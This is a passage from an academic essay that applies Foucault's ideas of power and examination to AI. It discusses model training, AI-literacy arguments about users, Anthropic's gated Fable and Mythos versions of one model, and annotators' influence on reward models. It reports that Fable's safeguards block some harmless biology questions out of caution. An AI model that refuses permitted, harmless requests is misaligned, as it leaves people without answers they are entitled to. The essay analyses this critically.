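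A defender could switch to Deleuze's wider idea of power, which covers any relation of forces. Training a model involves power in that sense, but so does typing a letter. Under Foucault's own definition, training does not count as power. Prompting might, depending on what models are, but none of these experiments was designed to determine that.

### Annotators, users and developers

This objection does not apply to the people who train models, use them or build products with them, because they plainly could act otherwise. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, apply power-knowledge to users. They argue that a model's answers reflect whatever carried authority in its training text, such as peer-reviewed science, formal publications, and English-language and Western writing. Someone who treats the answers as neutral is therefore in a weaker position than someone who asks how the model came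 to frame them that way. They want AI courses to teach people to question AI systems and help govern them, as well as use them.

Lund and Teel present an argument without an experiment, and parts of it are weak. They say that every system of knowledge is selective and that selection is always a form of power, but this applies as much to a cookery book as to a language model. The advantage they ascribe to well-informed users also fits Bacon's model. They examined four sets of guidelines for teaching about AI and found little in them about who controls AI systems. They attribute this to the interests of the institutions that write such guidelines, which they say typically also create AI systems. But the four sets came from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD, none of which is known for building AI models. They also acknowledge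 that Penn State's guidelines explicitly discuss equity, labour and democracy.

Anthropic's treatment of its users is more concrete evidence. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block certain requests about biology and computer security. Only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which blocks less. Anthropic expects Fable's safeguards to keep blocking some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution".

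Suppose a student with no laboratory affiliation asks Fable 5.1 a harmless question about how a virus spreads, and the software blocks it. A vetted researcher could get the answer from the same underlying model. The student can rephrase her question, go to a library, use another company's model or apply for access. This is a power relation in Foucault's sense, and the vetting is a kind of examination.

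This case also resembles the cycle of examination that Foucault describes. Anthropic tested the model, assigned it to a class the company had defined, and chose safeguards that change what users can do. It then checked how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests and adjusted them, so Fable 5.1 blocks fewer of these requests than Fable 5 did at first. Companies that build products with the model also have to adapt, because a biology tutor that works under one set of safeguards may stop answering its pupils under another.

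The danger of biological weapons can explain why Anthropic blocks anything at all, and Bacon could have explained the rest as a company using its test results. To support Foucault, researchers would need to show that the safeguards affect what people come to know. They could follow two groups of similar biologists, one with access to Mythos 5.1 and one without, and see whether the group without access gave up certain questions or only took longer to answer them.

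Annotators would make an even better study, because they are examiners who can themselves be examined. A company can compare their choices, correct those who depart from its guidelines and stop hiring the ones who keep doing so. An annotator who would have preferred the answer listing possible causes may learn to choose the one recommending an ambulance, and the company will then train the reward model on her choice as a human preference. Researchers could measure how much of that "human preference" came from the company's instructions by giving two groups of annotators the same answers but different guidelines, then comparing reward models trained on each group's choices.
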